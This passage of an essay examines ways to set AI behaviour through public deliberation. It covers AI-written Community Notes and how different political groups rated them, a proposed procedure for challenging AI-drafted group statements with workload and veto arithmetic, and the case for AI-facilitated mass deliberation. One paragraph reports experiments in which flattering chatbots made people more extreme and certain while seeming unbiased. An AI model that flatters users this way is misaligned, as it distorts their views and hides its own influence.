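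An independent test suggests that AI-written notes appeal to some political groups more than others. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its notes with human ones, using 108,169 ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. 13% of the AI notes reached the public, compared with 18% of the human notes, partly because X gave the AI writer access to posts later, which left less time to collect ratings.

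Community Notes shows that cross-group ratings can work at very large scale, at least for short factual notes with sources. But its raters judge alone and don't have to answer each other, so it does not show that deliberation can work at that scale. A company that used the method for a reward model would also need a voting history for every annotator. The work on feedback gerrymandering showed that someone with such histories can steer the result by choosing who judges what.

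### Challenges during a deliberation

If an AI writes the group's statement, participants need a way to correct it. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes a procedure:

1. The system shows which contributions probably influenced each clause of the statement. It checks this partly by removing a contribution, writing the clause again and seeing what changes.
2. A participant who feels misrepresented flags a clause, attaches the original contribution and explains the problem in up to 100 words. The basic limit is three challenges per person per round.
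3. The system offers two or three other wordings, and the participant can choose one.
4. Human facilitators handle disputes that this does not settle. The target for reviewing a challenge is four hours.
5. Participants vote on the final statement. Facilitators can veto any output if they record their reasons, while participants can force a reconsideration if enough of them ask for one, for example 20%.

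In Zaghouani's hypothetical example, 12 of 200 people discussing urban transport want wheelchair-accessible vehicles, but the draft mentions only "inclusive design". One of the 12 challenges the clause and picks a better wording, and no facilitator has to step in.

Members of small groups get extra challenges. The limit is 3 + 2 × (1 − p), where p is the group's share of participants. The limit is 4.9 for the 12 people in the example and 4 for members of a group with half the participants, so the smaller group's advantage is less than one challenge.

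The review workload could grow very quickly. If 10,000 participants each submitted three challenges in a round, there would be 30,000 to review. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 2,500 hours, and finishing within four hours would require 625 reviewers. If only one participant in 20 submitted a single challenge, the reviews would take about 42 hours, and 11 reviewers could finish them within the same four hours.

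Zaghouani expects people to do much less work, estimating that facilitators would spend four hours on 5,000 participants and at least 24 hours on 50,000. This suggests roughly seven hours for 10,000 participants, which is enough for 84 five-minute reviews, or fewer than one per 100 participants. The plan therefore relies on software to settle nearly every challenge, including complaints about what the software wrote.

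Nobody has tested the procedure. Zaghouani presents it as a framework without results, and outlines a trial with about 750 people that would include a version without the challenge system. Such a trial would cost an estimated $11,000 to $15,000, which a large company could easily afford.

The veto rules also need work. If AAL speakers made up 2% of 10,000 participants, all 200 of them would fall far short of the 2,000 needed to force a reconsideration. A single facilitator could block the same statement. If the company employs the facilitators, it keeps the final say. People outside the deliberation cannot challenge a statement, because a challenger has to show that it misrepresents something they wrote.

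### The case for mass deliberation

In *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), Enríquez, Pei and Pentland make the strongest recent case that deliberation can work at scale. Traditional deliberations need trained facilitators and rarely include more than a few hundred people. A language model can prompt each person to think through their view, group thousands of contributions and keep discussions civil. Each extra participant adds mostly computing costs, which are falling fast. AI can also translate and simplify text for people who would otherwise be left out. They argue that AI should help people reason and find existing agreement, while letting them reach their own conclusions.

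Some of the evidence that deliberation works at scale is good. Enríquez and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI asked people to explain their views but gave them no new information. People moved away from extreme positions and felt no less in control. In other research, showing people accurate charts of what others thought increased agreement between political parties. Gudiño-Rosero reports that AI cut the time needed for the Israeli–Palestinian dialogues from months to hours, and that some of the resulting statements won 84–96% agreement. However, those participants were already working for peace, so the wider public might agree much less.

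Enríquez and colleagues acknowledge that the parts have worked in carefully designed settings but may not yet work reliably elsewhere. They cite experiments in which flattering chatbots made people more extreme and certain. People considered these chatbots unbiased, so asking participants whether the AI treated them fairly may not reveal the problem. People who let an AI form their opinions may also get less practice at reasoning for themselves.

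Some people will not take part if an AI is involved. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review of the field, describes a study in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to join a deliberation run with AI, especially if they were already sceptical of the technology. This is a particular problem for decisions about how AI should behave, because if sceptics stay away, inviting more people does not make the deliberation more representative.

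The case that deliberation can scale is strongest for increasing the number of participants. AI can reduce the work of organising and reading contributions, but people still need time to think about each question. If 10,000 people each spend 100 minutes on one question, they spend 16,667 hours in total. A company that needs 100,000 judgements will still have to let a model generalise from far fewer discussions.

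Revisions may take less time. If a company released four models a year and had groups of five discuss all 100 principles again each time, the discussions would take 667 hours a year. It could instead reopen only the principles that had led to successful complaints, and discussing ten of those would take about 17 hours. This works only if affected people can complain, because otherwise the company would not know which principles to reopen.
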